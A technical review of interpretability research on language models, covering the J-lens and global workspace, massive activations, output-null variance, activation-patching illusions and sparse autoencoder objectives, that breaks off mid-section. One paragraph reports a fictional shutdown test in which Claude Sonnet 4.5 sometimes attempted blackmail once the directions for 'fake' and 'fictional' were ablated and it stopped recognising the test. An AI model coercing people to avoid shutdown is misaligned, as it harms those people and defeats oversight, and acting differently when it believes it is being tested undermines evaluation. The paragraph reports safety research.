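One can also look for directions that affect what a model says, then measure how much variance they account for. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic did this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Gurnee and colleagues use a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to find concepts that a model is disposed to output as words, whether or not it does so. For each layer, they calculated how a tiny change in an activation would alter the final layer's activations at the same position and at later ones. They averaged the resulting Jacobians over 1,000 prompts, then multiplied the average by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores. This gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. The direction for "spider" is the one that, averaged over many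 contexts, most raises the score of "spider" at the current position or later ones.

The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

The vocabulary contains more tokens than the activation has dimensions, so the J-lens directions together could probably rebuild any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define a smaller set, the "J-space", which contains the points that can be reached by adding a few of the directions, usually at most 25, with positive weights. In the layers where the lens gives readable results, about 25 directions typically improve the reconstruction more than random directions would. After subtracting what the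 same number of random directions explains, they account for at most 10% of the activation variance. Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026), a community article, cautions that this figure is not a share of the model's dimensions or of its information.

The J-space does not contain every direction that affects the output. The lens averages signed effects across contexts, so a direction that raises a word's score in some contexts and lowers it in others can have an average effect of zero.

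To compare the J-space with everything else, Gurnee and colleagues needed a representation of a concept that didn't come from the lens. They recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. This also removes most of any component that all the activations share, even a large one. They then fitted 16 J-lens directions to each concept vector. The fitted part held a median of only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance, which for a single vector means its squared length.

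They tested both parts with prompts that asked the model to think of, say, a sport and then name it. They swapped one concept for another to try to make the model name a different sport. Swapping along the J-space part put the new sport among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping along the rest. Swapping along the J-lens direction for the word itself did so in 88%.

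### How much the swap results owe to their design

Gurnee and colleagues rescaled every change to the same size before these swaps, so the comparison tests sensitivity to each part but doesn't show which part contributes more at its natural size. If a concept vector has length 100 and the J-space part holds 6.5% of its squared length, that part is about 25 long and the rest is about 97 long. A small change affects a word's score in proportion to the change's length, so the J-space part must have more than about 3.8 times as much effect per unit of length to contribute more than the rest.

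The success rates don't show whether the J-space part contributes more at its natural size, since a trial counts as a success only when the new word crosses a threshold. In another experiment, they told the model that they might have planted a thought in its activations, added one part of a concept vector at various strengths, and asked what it noticed. At its best strength, the J-space part worked nearly as well as the J-lens directions. The rest of the vector produced few correct reports, even at strengths several times larger. So the J-space part probably does contribute more to these reports at natural size, despite being much shorter.

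A more serious difficulty is that Gurnee and colleagues chose the directions for their effect on the output, so some link between the lens and what the model says holds by construction, as they acknowledge. In the sports experiment, fitting the J-space part leaves a remainder nearly at right angles to the directions used in the fit. By the definition of the lens, a small step at right angles to a word's direction has no effect on that word's score, on average over contexts. If the word for the concept was among the 16 directions, as it probably was in most cases, the method almost guarantees that small steps along the remainder will barely change that word's score. The gap between 59% and 5% is therefore much less surprising than it looks. The experiment does add something, because a result that holds on average for small steps need not hold for large steps in one particular prompt.

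The same problem affects a control in which they swapped along the rest while holding the concept's J-lens components at their original values. The success rate fell from 5% to zero, and they concluded that even this small effect had passed through the J-space. But they held the components fixed at every layer, including the last few, where the direction for a word is practically the one that raises its score as the next token. Fixing that component there would keep the word out of the answer no matter how the swap's effect reached those layers.

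Two-step questions are a better test, because the concept the researchers swap is not the answer they measure. For 90 such prompts, Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations over other prompts that implied the same unspoken concept. They fitted 25 J-lens directions to each average, and these captured 10 to 15% of its variance. Swapping along the J-space part changed the model's top answer to the intended one in 61% of trials, and swapping along the rest did so in 28%. Holding the J-space components fixed lowered the 28% to 6%. The J-space part still had the larger effect despite its small share of the variance, but by a factor of about two, compared with twelve in the earlier experiment, whose design guaranteed more of the gap. The two experiments count success differently, so the factors aren't strictly comparable.

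Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the direction for "France" works only because it contains some of the direction for "Paris". They compared swapping the unspoken concept with swapping the answer itself, at different depths. The concept swap took effect about 17 percent earlier in the model, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has worked out the answer.

Another experiment tested whether the same swap works across different questions. Replacing France with China should change the capital, language and continent that the model gives. Over 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the model gave the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials. These swaps exchange amounts already present in the activation, so they are close to natural size. Doubling their strength raised the count to 101. Countries worked best and numbers worst. Overall, the J-lens directions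 can stand in for a concept in many uses, but the model also relies on much else.

### Removing the J-space from a running model

Ablation does measure the J-space's contribution at its natural size. At every token, Gurnee and colleagues found the ten most active J-lens directions and removed the activation's component along each, over a band of layers. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation wouldn't simply delete the answer.

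The model's scores hardly changed on multiple-choice exam questions, finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage, classifying sentiment, or judging whether a sentence is acceptable English. But its scores fell well below those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on analogies, trivia, summaries, translation, sonnets and simple ciphers. On two-step questions, the heaviest ablation brought accuracy close to zero. Performance on school maths problems dropped much less when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that written steps can replace steps in the J-space.

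The ablation disturbed most predictions on ordinary text much less than it disturbed answers to two-step questions, so a test that averages over ordinary text could miss most of the damage. If these results are a fair guide, an explanation that omitted the J-space could account for around 90% of the activation variance and keep the model fluent while removing almost all of its ability to answer two-step questions without writing anything down.

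Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks that survive ablation as automatic and the ones that fail as requiring flexible reasoning. They admit that this division isn't always intuitive, and suggest that "automatic" could be defined as whatever doesn't depend on the J-space. The claim that automatic tasks survive would then be true whatever the results were. The format of the tasks may matter too. The model only has to pick an option or copy part of a text in most of the tasks that survive, but has to come up with its own words in most of those that fail. Removing directions for words could make this harder even when a task needs little reasoning. Hugging Face also note that stronger ablations, or ablations at later layers, can make the model's text incoherent, so the damage is not confined to reasoning.

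A more controlled experiment tested several tasks that depend on the same information. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model said French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Results were similar for all eight passages they tried. So when the model writes, it must use information about the language that lies outside the swapped directions. Much of the variance outside the J-space may carry information used in this way, so a small share of variance can be essential for one behaviour and irrelevant to another.

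Small parts of the J-space can also affect behaviour that matters for safety. In a fictional test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that was about to be shut down and could blackmail the executive responsible. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" as the model read the prompt. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments, the model said it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13. The model still refused in most runs, usually on ethical grounds.

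### Outside commentary and replications

Anthropic invited several outside experts to comment on the paper. In Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, two of the neuroscientists behind the theory that inspired the work accept that the J-space holds less than 10% of the variance and call the finding a landmark. They point out that the J-space's directions use the same units that carry everything else, not a separate group, so one couldn't find it by looking for units that behave differently.

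Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated the core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026), he says he is persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives useful access to it. He is less sure about its finer properties, some of which may not hold in other models. He also expects the lens's errors to matter more when researchers intervene than when they only read from it. An ablation removes only part of a concept, and the error in the direction can disturb other things, so the ablation results are hard to read as an exact measure of what the J-space contributes.

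Swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the unspoken concept on some of the Qwen prompts Nanda looked at. We would expect this if "France" and "Paris" shared a general direction for Frenchness, so the model never had to take two separate steps. He thinks this explanation is unlikely overall, because in Anthropic's results swapping the concept worked much better than swapping the answer in the middle layers.

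His review lists four claims to assess, none of them about the share of variance. A LessWrong post, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, reports an unsuccessful replication attempt on a much older and smaller model. The attempt tested whether the lens corrects for differences in how successive layers represent the same content, which concerns reading activations, not how much variance the readable part holds.

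## Why large parts of the variance can leave the output unchanged

Activations can also vary widely along a direction without changing the measured output. The network may depend on the value being large but not on how it varies, later layers may discard the variation, or the variation may affect an output that nobody measured. Experiments can also miss a real effect, or create one that the network never produces by itself.

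### Values that the network needs but that could be constant

Massive activations are the best-studied case. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), Sun, Chen and colleagues fed short sentences to LLaMA2-7B and found that at most four of about 40,000 activations in a middle layer were massive. The largest was about 2,600, while a typical activation was 0.2. They changed the massive activations at the layer where these first appear and let the rest of the network run as usual.

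Setting the massive values to zero made the model's perplexity effectively infinite and reduced its average accuracy on five question-answering tests from 69% to 37%, about what guessing would achieve. Setting the same number of ordinary values to zero did no harm. But when Sun and colleagues set the massive values to their average over 100 other passages, accuracy went from 68.95% to 68.94%.

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on more than a dozen models. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text, with Sun and colleagues' result for LLaMA2-13B in the first row:

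| Model | Unchanged | Massive values set to zero | Massive values set to their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.88 | 5,729 | 4.88 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Using the average was harmless in all of these models, but using zeros caused anything from slight to total damage. Owen and colleagues couldn't find a clear predictor of which models will break.

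In the last column, "average" means the average of the massive values, not the average over all tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest value has a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141. If one token in 100 has such a value and all other tokens have a value close to zero in that dimension, the difference between the two kinds of token contributes 0.01 × 0.99 × 2,557², or about 64,700, to the variance. The variation among the massive values contributes only 0.01 × 141², or about 200. Fixing the massive values at their average therefore removes only 0.3% of the variance in that dimension. The other 99.7% comes from the difference between tokens that have a massive value and tokens that don't, and the model breaks without it. This is also why fixing PC1 at its average over *all* tokens can badly damage a model.

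The result is different if we look only at the tokens with massive values. LLaMA2-7B's two largest values have standard deviations of 141 and 83, so their variances add up to about 26,800. If each of the other 4,094 numbers in the activation had a standard deviation of 0.6, the highest that Sun and colleagues list for ordinary values, their variances would add up to about 1,500. The two massive values would then account for about 95% of the variance among these tokens, yet the model performs just as well when their variance is removed. An explanation scored only on these tokens could therefore get about 95% by describing fluctuations that don't affect the output.

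These values create attention sinks. Sun and colleagues found that what later tokens copy from a sink is nearly the same every time, so it acts like a constant added to the network's calculation. Normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size before a layer reads it, probably helps to remove the remaining variation. The two largest values make up almost the whole length of the vector, and each varies by about 5.5% of its mean, which suggests that they rise and fall together. If they do, rescaling cancels nearly all of the change.

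The constancy may not be useful in itself. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that making the activations at these tokens less uniform improved performance on several tasks.

### Variation that the later layers discard

Suppose the last activation before the output has three numbers, *p*, *q* and *r*, with variances of 50, 5 and 45. The network chooses between two tokens, whose scores are *p* + *q* and *p* − *q*. If the activation is (3, 1, 5), the scores are 4 and 2, which gives probabilities of 88% and 12%. Changing *p* to 10 and *r* to −20 gives scores of 11 and 9, but the probabilities stay the same because changing *p* shifts both scores by the same amount and neither score depends on *r*. So 95% of the variance has no effect on the output probabilities, while changing *q* from 1 to −1 swaps them.

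Now suppose the network first rescales the activation to a length of 10. Doubling all three numbers makes no difference, because the rescaling undoes it. But *r* now affects the output, even though the weights on it are zero. With (3, 1, 5), the first token gets a probability of 97%. With (3, 1, 20), the activation is longer, so rescaling shrinks *q*, and the probability falls to 73%. Zero weights on a direction therefore don't show that it has no effect on the output.

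In the middle of a network, even the overall scale matters. Doubling an activation in the residual stream leaves the next layer's rescaled input unchanged, so the layer adds an output of the same size as before. But it adds this output to a vector twice as long, so the output changes the vector's direction less.

Directions that have no effect on later components are common in some parts of a network and rare in others. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, note that each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden units, whose values a weight matrix maps to 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions, three-quarters of the total, therefore have no effect on anything later. But in the residual stream after layer 8, they found no direction that had no effect on any later component. For most explanations of the residual stream, it is therefore more realistic that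 the missed variance lies in a direction that only weakly affects the output, or that the error is small enough to stay on a plateau, where the output barely changes.

### Variation that matters later or for another output

Neuroscientists met the same problem in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement. It is active well before a movement begins, but muscle activity hardly changes during the preparation. To find out why, Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014), in *Cortical activity in the null space*, recorded from monkeys that could see a target but had to wait for a signal before reaching for it. While a monkey held still, the changes in its neurons' activity largely cancelled out in the combined signal to the muscles. For example, if two groups of neurons excite a muscle equally strongly, one group can become more active and the other less active by the same amount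 without changing the total signal the muscle receives.

Researchers call activity that doesn't affect the output "output-null". In *Constraints on neural redundancy*, ten measures of neural activity determine a cursor's velocity in two dimensions, so activity can change in the remaining eight dimensions without changing the velocity at all.

The 2024 review *Preparatory activity and the expansive null-space* describes output-null activity as necessary for the overall computation, even though it doesn't drive movement directly. In the mathematical model in *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation*, some preparatory activity has to be right because it affects the coming movement, while the rest can fluctuate freely. Recording the muscles during the wait before the movement doesn't reveal which is which, because neither kind affects them yet.

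Lebedev (2017), in *Commentary: Cortical activity in the null space*, argues that this account appears to contradict some earlier results. He notes that in the earlier standard explanation, preparatory activity is a weaker version of the activity during movement, too weak to reach the muscles.

Language models have a similar delay. In the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the model can predict "to" at "keys" without using the fact that the noun is plural, but it needs this fact to choose "are" four words later. Removing this information from the activation at "keys" seems harmless if someone measures only the next prediction. The massive values at the first token also mainly affect predictions at later positions.

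This may also explain part of Quemy's result for GPT-2's final layer, where removing the variation along the two highest-variance directions did not worsen predictions. No attention layers remain after that point, so a massive value at one token can no longer affect other tokens. Doing the same earlier in the network could harm predictions much more.

Some information affects only certain tasks. For example, the part of a concept vector outside the J-space had little effect on which word Claude Sonnet 4.5 named, but it may affect other tasks.

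### Strong activity that contributes little

A unit can also be very active and contribute little to the output, or even oppose it. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, mostly in ResNet-50, a network that classifies images. To estimate how much each hidden unit raises or lowers the score of the network's top answer, their method, CODEC, adds up the unit's effect over a series of small steps from a baseline to the actual input. It then trains a sparse autoencoder on these contributions instead of the activations.

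Across 50,000 images, the contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than the activity was, at every layer examined. (A channel is a group of units that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image.) In the early layers, channels that strongly supported the top answer in some parts of an image tended to strongly oppose it in others, which cancelled much of their effect. In later layers, a channel was more likely to only support or only oppose the answer. Activity can't show this difference because it is never negative in this network, even when a unit opposes the answer.

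The contributions were also a better guide than activity to which channels the network needs. Melander and colleagues had to remove fewer channels to make the network fail at recognising one kind of object when they chose them by contribution than when they chose them by activity. For black widow spiders, removing about 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy but hardly changed accuracy on other classes.

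This supports the idea that much activity is irrelevant to a given answer, but it doesn't measure how much of the *variance* is irrelevant, because activity that is the same on every image can contribute a lot while explaining no variance. Contributions to a single score can also mislead. In the three-number example above, *p* contributes 3 of the top token's 4 points but doesn't affect the probabilities, because it adds the same 3 points to the other token. Melander and colleagues also tested models of the retina and a vision transformer, where removing channels gave weaker results. They have not yet applied the full method to a language model.

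### Backup components can hide a loss

If removing a component doesn't change the output, another component may have taken over its function. McGrath and colleagues found that normally inactive parts of a language model can become active when researchers remove another part. Wang and colleagues had earlier found that when GPT-2 does the Mary-and-John task, some attention heads copy the right name to the output and others act as backups for them.

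Suppose component A supplies a logit difference of 3 in favour of the right name. Component B normally adds nothing, but supplies 2.5 when A is missing. Removing A lowers the difference from 3 to 2.5, so A appears to account for only 17% of the effect. Removing B alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the difference to zero.

Ablating components one at a time would therefore miss nearly all of this effect. Researchers can instead remove A while holding B at its value from a normal run, which shows what A contributes in ordinary use, or remove both, which shows how much the network depends on the pair. With many possible backups, though, nobody can test every combination.

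### Effects that the network does not normally produce

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and conclude from an experiment that a direction matters when it normally has no effect. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy network that has three hidden units. For an input *x*, the units hold *x*, 0 and *x*, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the network copies its input. The first unit varies but isn't used to compute the output, while the second is used but is always zero.

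In activation patching, researchers copy an activation, or part of one, from a run on one input into a run on another. Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1, or 5. The third unit normally carries the input to the output, but the patch makes this direction appear to do so. This happens because the first unit differs between the inputs, and patching along this direction turns part of that difference into a change in the second unit. Patching along the first unit *minus* the second gives (3, −2, 1) and an output of −3. The two effects on the output, +4 and −4, cancel if we copy both units in full.

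To look for this in GPT-2 small, they used pairs of prompts like the Mary-and-John example that differed only in the order of the two names. They trained a direction so that patching along it would make the model give the wrong name a higher logit than the right one, then tested it on new names and sentence templates. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference in favour of the right name. A reduction of 100% means that the average difference is zero.

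| What they copied | Hidden units of the layer 8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| The trained direction | 47% | 141% |
| Only the part that later weights read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the unread part | 0% | 14% |

(In the residual stream, "read" means read by the three main heads that copy the name. Other components can read the rest, which is why that part still has some effect.)

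In the residual stream, all the rows except the last agree fairly well. In the MLP, copying everything slightly increased the model's preference for the right answer, but copying only along the trained direction cut it by almost half. Removing the unread part of that direction eliminated most of the effect, even though the unread part has no effect alone. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the patch activated a normally inactive pathway. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect is poor evidence of anything the MLP had learned.

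*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion". It shows that the toy network's third unit, which does carry the signal, fails the same test. Patching only the part of its direction that the output weights act on gives 1.8 instead of 5, so a fifth of the change remains.

However, this calculation uses the read part at its shortened length, whereas Makelov and colleagues define a patch with a vector of length 1. Rescaling the read part to length 1 makes the output exactly 5. (According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this network it removes the loss.) The misleading direction also passes the rescaled test, because the network has only one output and so the read part of any direction lies along the same line. We therefore can't tell from this toy network whether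 the test separates real directions from misleading ones.

Wu and colleagues' objections to the GPT-2 experiment are about how to measure behaviour. Patching the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They add that halving the logit difference can barely change the output, as when the right name's probability falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. In this experiment, though, GPT-2's average difference was about 3.5, so the patch reduced the odds from roughly 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one component, because several such components together would change the answer.

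Wu and colleagues have a stronger case against a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction might only force one particular answer. The experiment with names avoids this problem because it tested on new names and templates.

The two groups also disagree about what counts as a discovery. The MLP may contain two signals about the order of the names whose effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept this possibility but think it unlikely, because the same argument would apply to nearly every MLP between two components that communicate. Wu and colleagues would regard such structure as a fact about the network worth knowing.

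If we want to know whether the *natural* variation in a component matters, it makes sense to copy the whole component. On real inputs, the parts of an activation change together, and a patch along one direction separates them. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, recommend the whole activation as the reference for any trained direction. They prove that for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. By this rule, if the trained direction in GPT-2's MLP has an effect of 47% and the whole has one of −8%, the rest must have an effect of about −55%. (This is only a rough estimate because the changes may not be small.)

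Patching along a trained direction often changes the output more than replacing the whole input does. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction on film reviews in a small Qwen model and patched along it just before the output. This moved the model's answer three times as far as replacing the entire review did. Training directions to match the effect of replacing the input, rather than to make the effect as large as possible, removed most of the excess.

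### What a test of irrelevance has to vary

A researcher who claims that a direction holding, say, 60% of the variance has no effect on a model's behaviour should test more than one replacement value. Setting the component to zero shows whether the network needs it at all, and setting it to its average shows whether the network needs its variation. Values from other inputs keep the component within its usual range, but they can still combine unnaturally with the rest of the activation. The researcher should also state which tokens the average covers, as the massive activations show.

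Experiments should also change several places at once. In the film reviews that Tanyel and Ayvaz used, two words differed between the positive and negative versions. Patching the activation at either word in an early layer moved the answer only about half as far as patching the whole layer, because the model could still use the other word. If a model stored the same fact at two positions and needed only one copy, patching either position alone would not change the answer.

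The tests also have to vary which output they measure. Measuring KL divergence at all later positions would catch delayed effects, and using a range of tasks would catch information that the model uses only occasionally. The inputs should include pairs that differ in whatever the direction might represent. If the direction matters for one input in 1,000 and removing it causes a divergence of 2 nats there, the average over ordinary text is only 0.002 nats. An average that small is easy to dismiss, so the largest effects on single inputs need checking as well.

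## Explanations trained on one measure and judged by the other

Most autoencoders learn to reduce squared error in reconstructing activations, so they have to describe whatever varies most, even if later layers discard it. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) instead trained dictionaries to match the output of GPT-2 small. These dictionaries preserved the model's predictions with fewer features but reconstructed its activations much less accurately. Natural language autoencoders, a later method that describes activations in ordinary English, learn from reconstruction alone.

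### Dictionaries trained on the output

At each training step, Braun and colleagues splice the autoencoder's reconstruction into GPT-2 and run the remaining layers. They then adjust the encoder and decoder to reduce the KL divergence between the new predictions and the original ones, while GPT-2's weights stay fixed. A penalty on the feature scores keeps the number of active features low. This "end-to-end" objective does not reward a reconstruction for resembling the original activation.

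The table compares three autoencoders from halfway through the network that reduce its performance by similar amounts when spliced in. The third has an extra training term, explained below.

| What the autoencoder learns to match | Active features per token | Features in use | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 69 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The output | 28 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and later layers' activations | 37 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

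The end-to-end autoencoder needs fewer than half as many active features as the ordinary one for the same increase in loss. With about 40 active features each, the ordinary autoencoder adds 0.23 nats of loss and the end-to-end one adds 0.10. Giving the ordinary autoencoder a larger dictionary or twice as much training text made no noticeable difference, so extra compute probably doesn't explain the gap.

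End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long. Karvonen's alternative uses less compute by training on squared error as usual and adding the KL term only briefly at the end.

However, the end-to-end autoencoders reconstruct activations less accurately. Part of their error is in scale. At layer 10, leaving out the first token of each text, the ordinary autoencoder returns activations at 91% of their original length on average, while the end-to-end one returns them at 15%. Even with exactly the right direction, a reconstruction at 15% of the original length would leave 72% of the original squared length unexplained. Rescaling the activations before comparing them improves the end-to-end scores a lot, but these autoencoders also reproduce the direction less accurately.

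The first token lowers the variance score further. At layer 6, the end-to-end autoencoder reconstructs that token's massive activation at about 11% of its original length. In short passages, where this token supplies nearly all the variance in GPT-2's activations, that error alone would leave about four-fifths of the variance unexplained.

### The same output by a different route

The shrinkage does little direct harm because the next layer rescales its input, but what the later layers add then has a much larger effect than usual. The model can reach the right prediction through a rather different calculation.

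Braun and colleagues worried from the start that an end-to-end dictionary could learn to exploit a transformation in a later layer that the network doesn't normally use, or uses for something else.

The toy network of Makelov and colleagues shows how much the two measures could disagree. Its three hidden units hold *x*, 0 and *x*, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. If a dictionary returned 0, *x*/2 and 0 instead, the output would be exactly right, so the KL divergence would be zero. But the signal would travel through a unit that is normally zero, and if *x* averages zero, the variance explained would be −12.5%.

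GPT-2 shows signs of something similar. The end-to-end reconstruction leads to much larger errors in the activations at every later layer than the ordinary one, even though the predictions are about equally good. Two end-to-end autoencoders trained from different random starts also learn quite different features. If many different dictionaries can produce the same output, we can't tell from a good KL score which of them, if any, describes what GPT-2 does.

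To discourage such shortcuts, Braun and colleagues add a second loss, the squared error in the activations at all later layers. This reduces the errors at those layers to about the same level as the ordinary autoencoder's, and makes the learned features similar across random starts. The number of active features per token rises modestly, from 28 to 37.

The added loss couldn't detect the shortcut in the toy network, because no layer lies between the hidden units and the output. It also brings back some of the original problem, because information the network doesn't use can stay in the residual stream and add to the squared error at every later layer. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the term may encourage features that matter less to the output. Two remainders of the same size can also point in different directions, so similar errors at later layers are only weak evidence of a similar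 calculation. A stronger test would be to make the same change in both runs and compare the effects, as Ameisen and colleagues did with their replacement models.

One example from layer 10 does show the method saving capacity. The direction of highest variance there is almost exactly the direction of the first token's massive activation. The autoencoder with the added loss reproduces the value along this direction nearly perfectly at the first token (a correlation of 0.996) and poorly everywhere else (0.262). To see whether the other values mattered, Braun and colleagues swapped them for values from other texts. The KL divergence was only 0.01 nats, less than for any other of the top 30 principal components. The ordinary autoencoder reproduced the values faithfully anyway. It had a cluster of 593 features pointing partly away from this direction, while the other autoencoder had only 2 features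 in the same region. (At this layer the added loss had a fiftieth of the weight it had at the earlier ones, which probably made the direction easier to drop.)

The gain in efficiency didn't make the features harder to understand. A language model wrote a description of each feature, and a second model used that description to predict where the feature would be active. The two kinds of dictionary scored about the same on this test when they had similar numbers of active features.

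### Lower loss with a higher KL divergence

In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) still train their autoencoder on squared error, but they use the model's predictions to choose which activations it sees. For each token, they estimate how much the next token's probability depends on the activation at each of nine layers, by multiplying the activation by its gradient. The autoencoder receives only the activation from the highest-scoring layer. In testing, they put the reconstruction back into the model at that layer, which can differ from token to token.

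They compared it on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with several other types. TopK is the design that Gao and colleagues used, ReLU and Gated are other single-layer designs, and RouteSAE uses a trained router to choose the layer. With 64 active features per token, they report:

| Autoencoder | Change in loss (nats) | Squared error, normalised | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScopeSAE | −0.20 | 0.24 | 495 |
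| TopK | +0.10 | 0.13 | 109 |
| RouteSAE | +0.11 | 0.17 | 83 |
| ReLU | above 0 | 0.36 | 651 |
| Gated | above 0 | 0.36 | 659 |

With ScopeSAE spliced in, Llama predicts the text better than it does with its own activations, which gives a loss recovered of 103%. But ScopeSAE has a higher squared error than TopK and RouteSAE and changes the predictions far more than they do. RouteSAE and TopK also rank differently depending on the measure. Their splices aren't really equivalent, though, because RouteSAE's router chose layer 3 for 99.4% of tokens, while the TopK autoencoder works at layer 11.

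ScopeSAE chooses the layer using the token that actually comes next, so it might benefit from seeing the answer. Zeng and colleagues checked this by using Llama's own top prediction instead, and the loss still fell by 0.21 nats.

Their explanation is that the autoencoder filters out parts of the activation that are irrelevant to the prediction. To test it, they split the remainder at each token into a part along the gradient of the next token's log-probability and a part perpendicular to it. Adding the perpendicular part back to the reconstruction raised the loss by 0.33 nats, while adding back the part along the gradient lowered it by 0.11 nats.

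This shows that leaving out the right-angled part helps, but calling it "irrelevant" is inaccurate. By definition, a very small step at right angles to the gradient has no effect on that prediction, so the 0.33 nats must come from the remainder being large or from its effects on predictions at later tokens. Nearly all of the original activation is also at right angles to the gradient, so this category covers almost everything the model represents.

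Zeng and colleagues attribute the high KL divergence to the same filtering, which moves probability towards the right token and therefore away from Llama's original predictions. The numbers don't fit this explanation very well. Their KL figures seem to be totals over passages of 512 tokens, which would put ScopeSAE's KL divergence at about 0.97 nats per token. Raising the right token's probability from 50% to 61% would lower the loss by 0.2 nats, but if the other tokens shrank in proportion, the KL divergence would be only about 0.025 nats. Real gains are spread less evenly and would produce a higher KL divergence. Still, ScopeSAE seems to change Llama's predictions in many ways that have little to do with the improvement.

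The reported figures also imply a high loss for unmodified Llama, about 4 nats on this web text. GPT-2 small, which is several times smaller, had a loss of 3.14 on similar text in the end-to-end experiments. The comparison is rough because the two models divide text into tokens differently, but it suggests that the instruction-tuned Llama had plenty of room to improve on ordinary web pages. A splice could lower the loss by undoing some of the effects of instruction tuning, without explaining anything about the model.

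Zeng and colleagues also ran a short fine-tune on a further 20 million tokens, training only the decoder and adding a KL term to the squared error. The KL divergence fell from 495 to 98, slightly below TopK's. The change in loss relative to the original model went from −0.20 to +0.07, so the improvement disappeared.

They take this as evidence that the improvement came from their choice of activations. However, a KL term pulls the predictions back toward Llama's own, including its mistakes, so it would erase an improvement from any source. The experiment is more informative about the two measures. The fine-tuned version predicts the text less well but matches Llama better, and anyone trying to explain Llama would want the closer match.

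### Whether the effects of features add up

Squared error, loss and KL divergence all score a reconstruction as a whole. But researchers often study features one at a time and then combine them, assuming that their effects add up. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) tests that assumption.

For each prompt, they take the 16 most active features at one token and remove different subsets of them. They leave the rest of the activation in place, including the part the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. They record one number for the model's behaviour, such as how strongly it prefers "are" to "is". There are 65,536 possible subsets of 16 features, so they sample 384. They use 256 of these to fit a formula that adds up a fixed effect for each feature, then test it on the other 128.

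Their measure, the SAE additivity residual (SAR), is the share of the variation in behaviour across subsets of features that the best additive formula does not explain. Suppose either of two features alone is enough for the right answer, as with backup components. The behaviour is 1 when at least one feature is present and 0 when both are missing. The best additive formula predicts 0.25 with neither feature, 0.75 with one and 1.25 with both. Each prediction is off by 0.25, which gives an SAR of one third.

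In the main tests on Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B, the median SAR was between 1.5% and 8.2%, so adding up separate effects worked well. It was often between 10% and 30% at earlier layers, where more computation follows. Addition did much worse for steering. When Ma and colleagues added combinations of 16 published steering directions to Llama-3.1 8B, an additive formula failed to explain 64% of the variation in the model's accuracy on exam questions. Including a term for each pair of directions cut this to 39%.

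They then asked whether unexplained variance could predict where the additive formula would fail. For six autoencoders at the same layer of Gemma-3 1B, they compared it with two kinds of error. A sign error means that the formula is wrong about whether removing a subset raises or lowers the behaviour. Selection regret is how far the subset that the formula ranks highest falls short of the best one. The table gives rank correlations over 1,800 data points for each behaviour:

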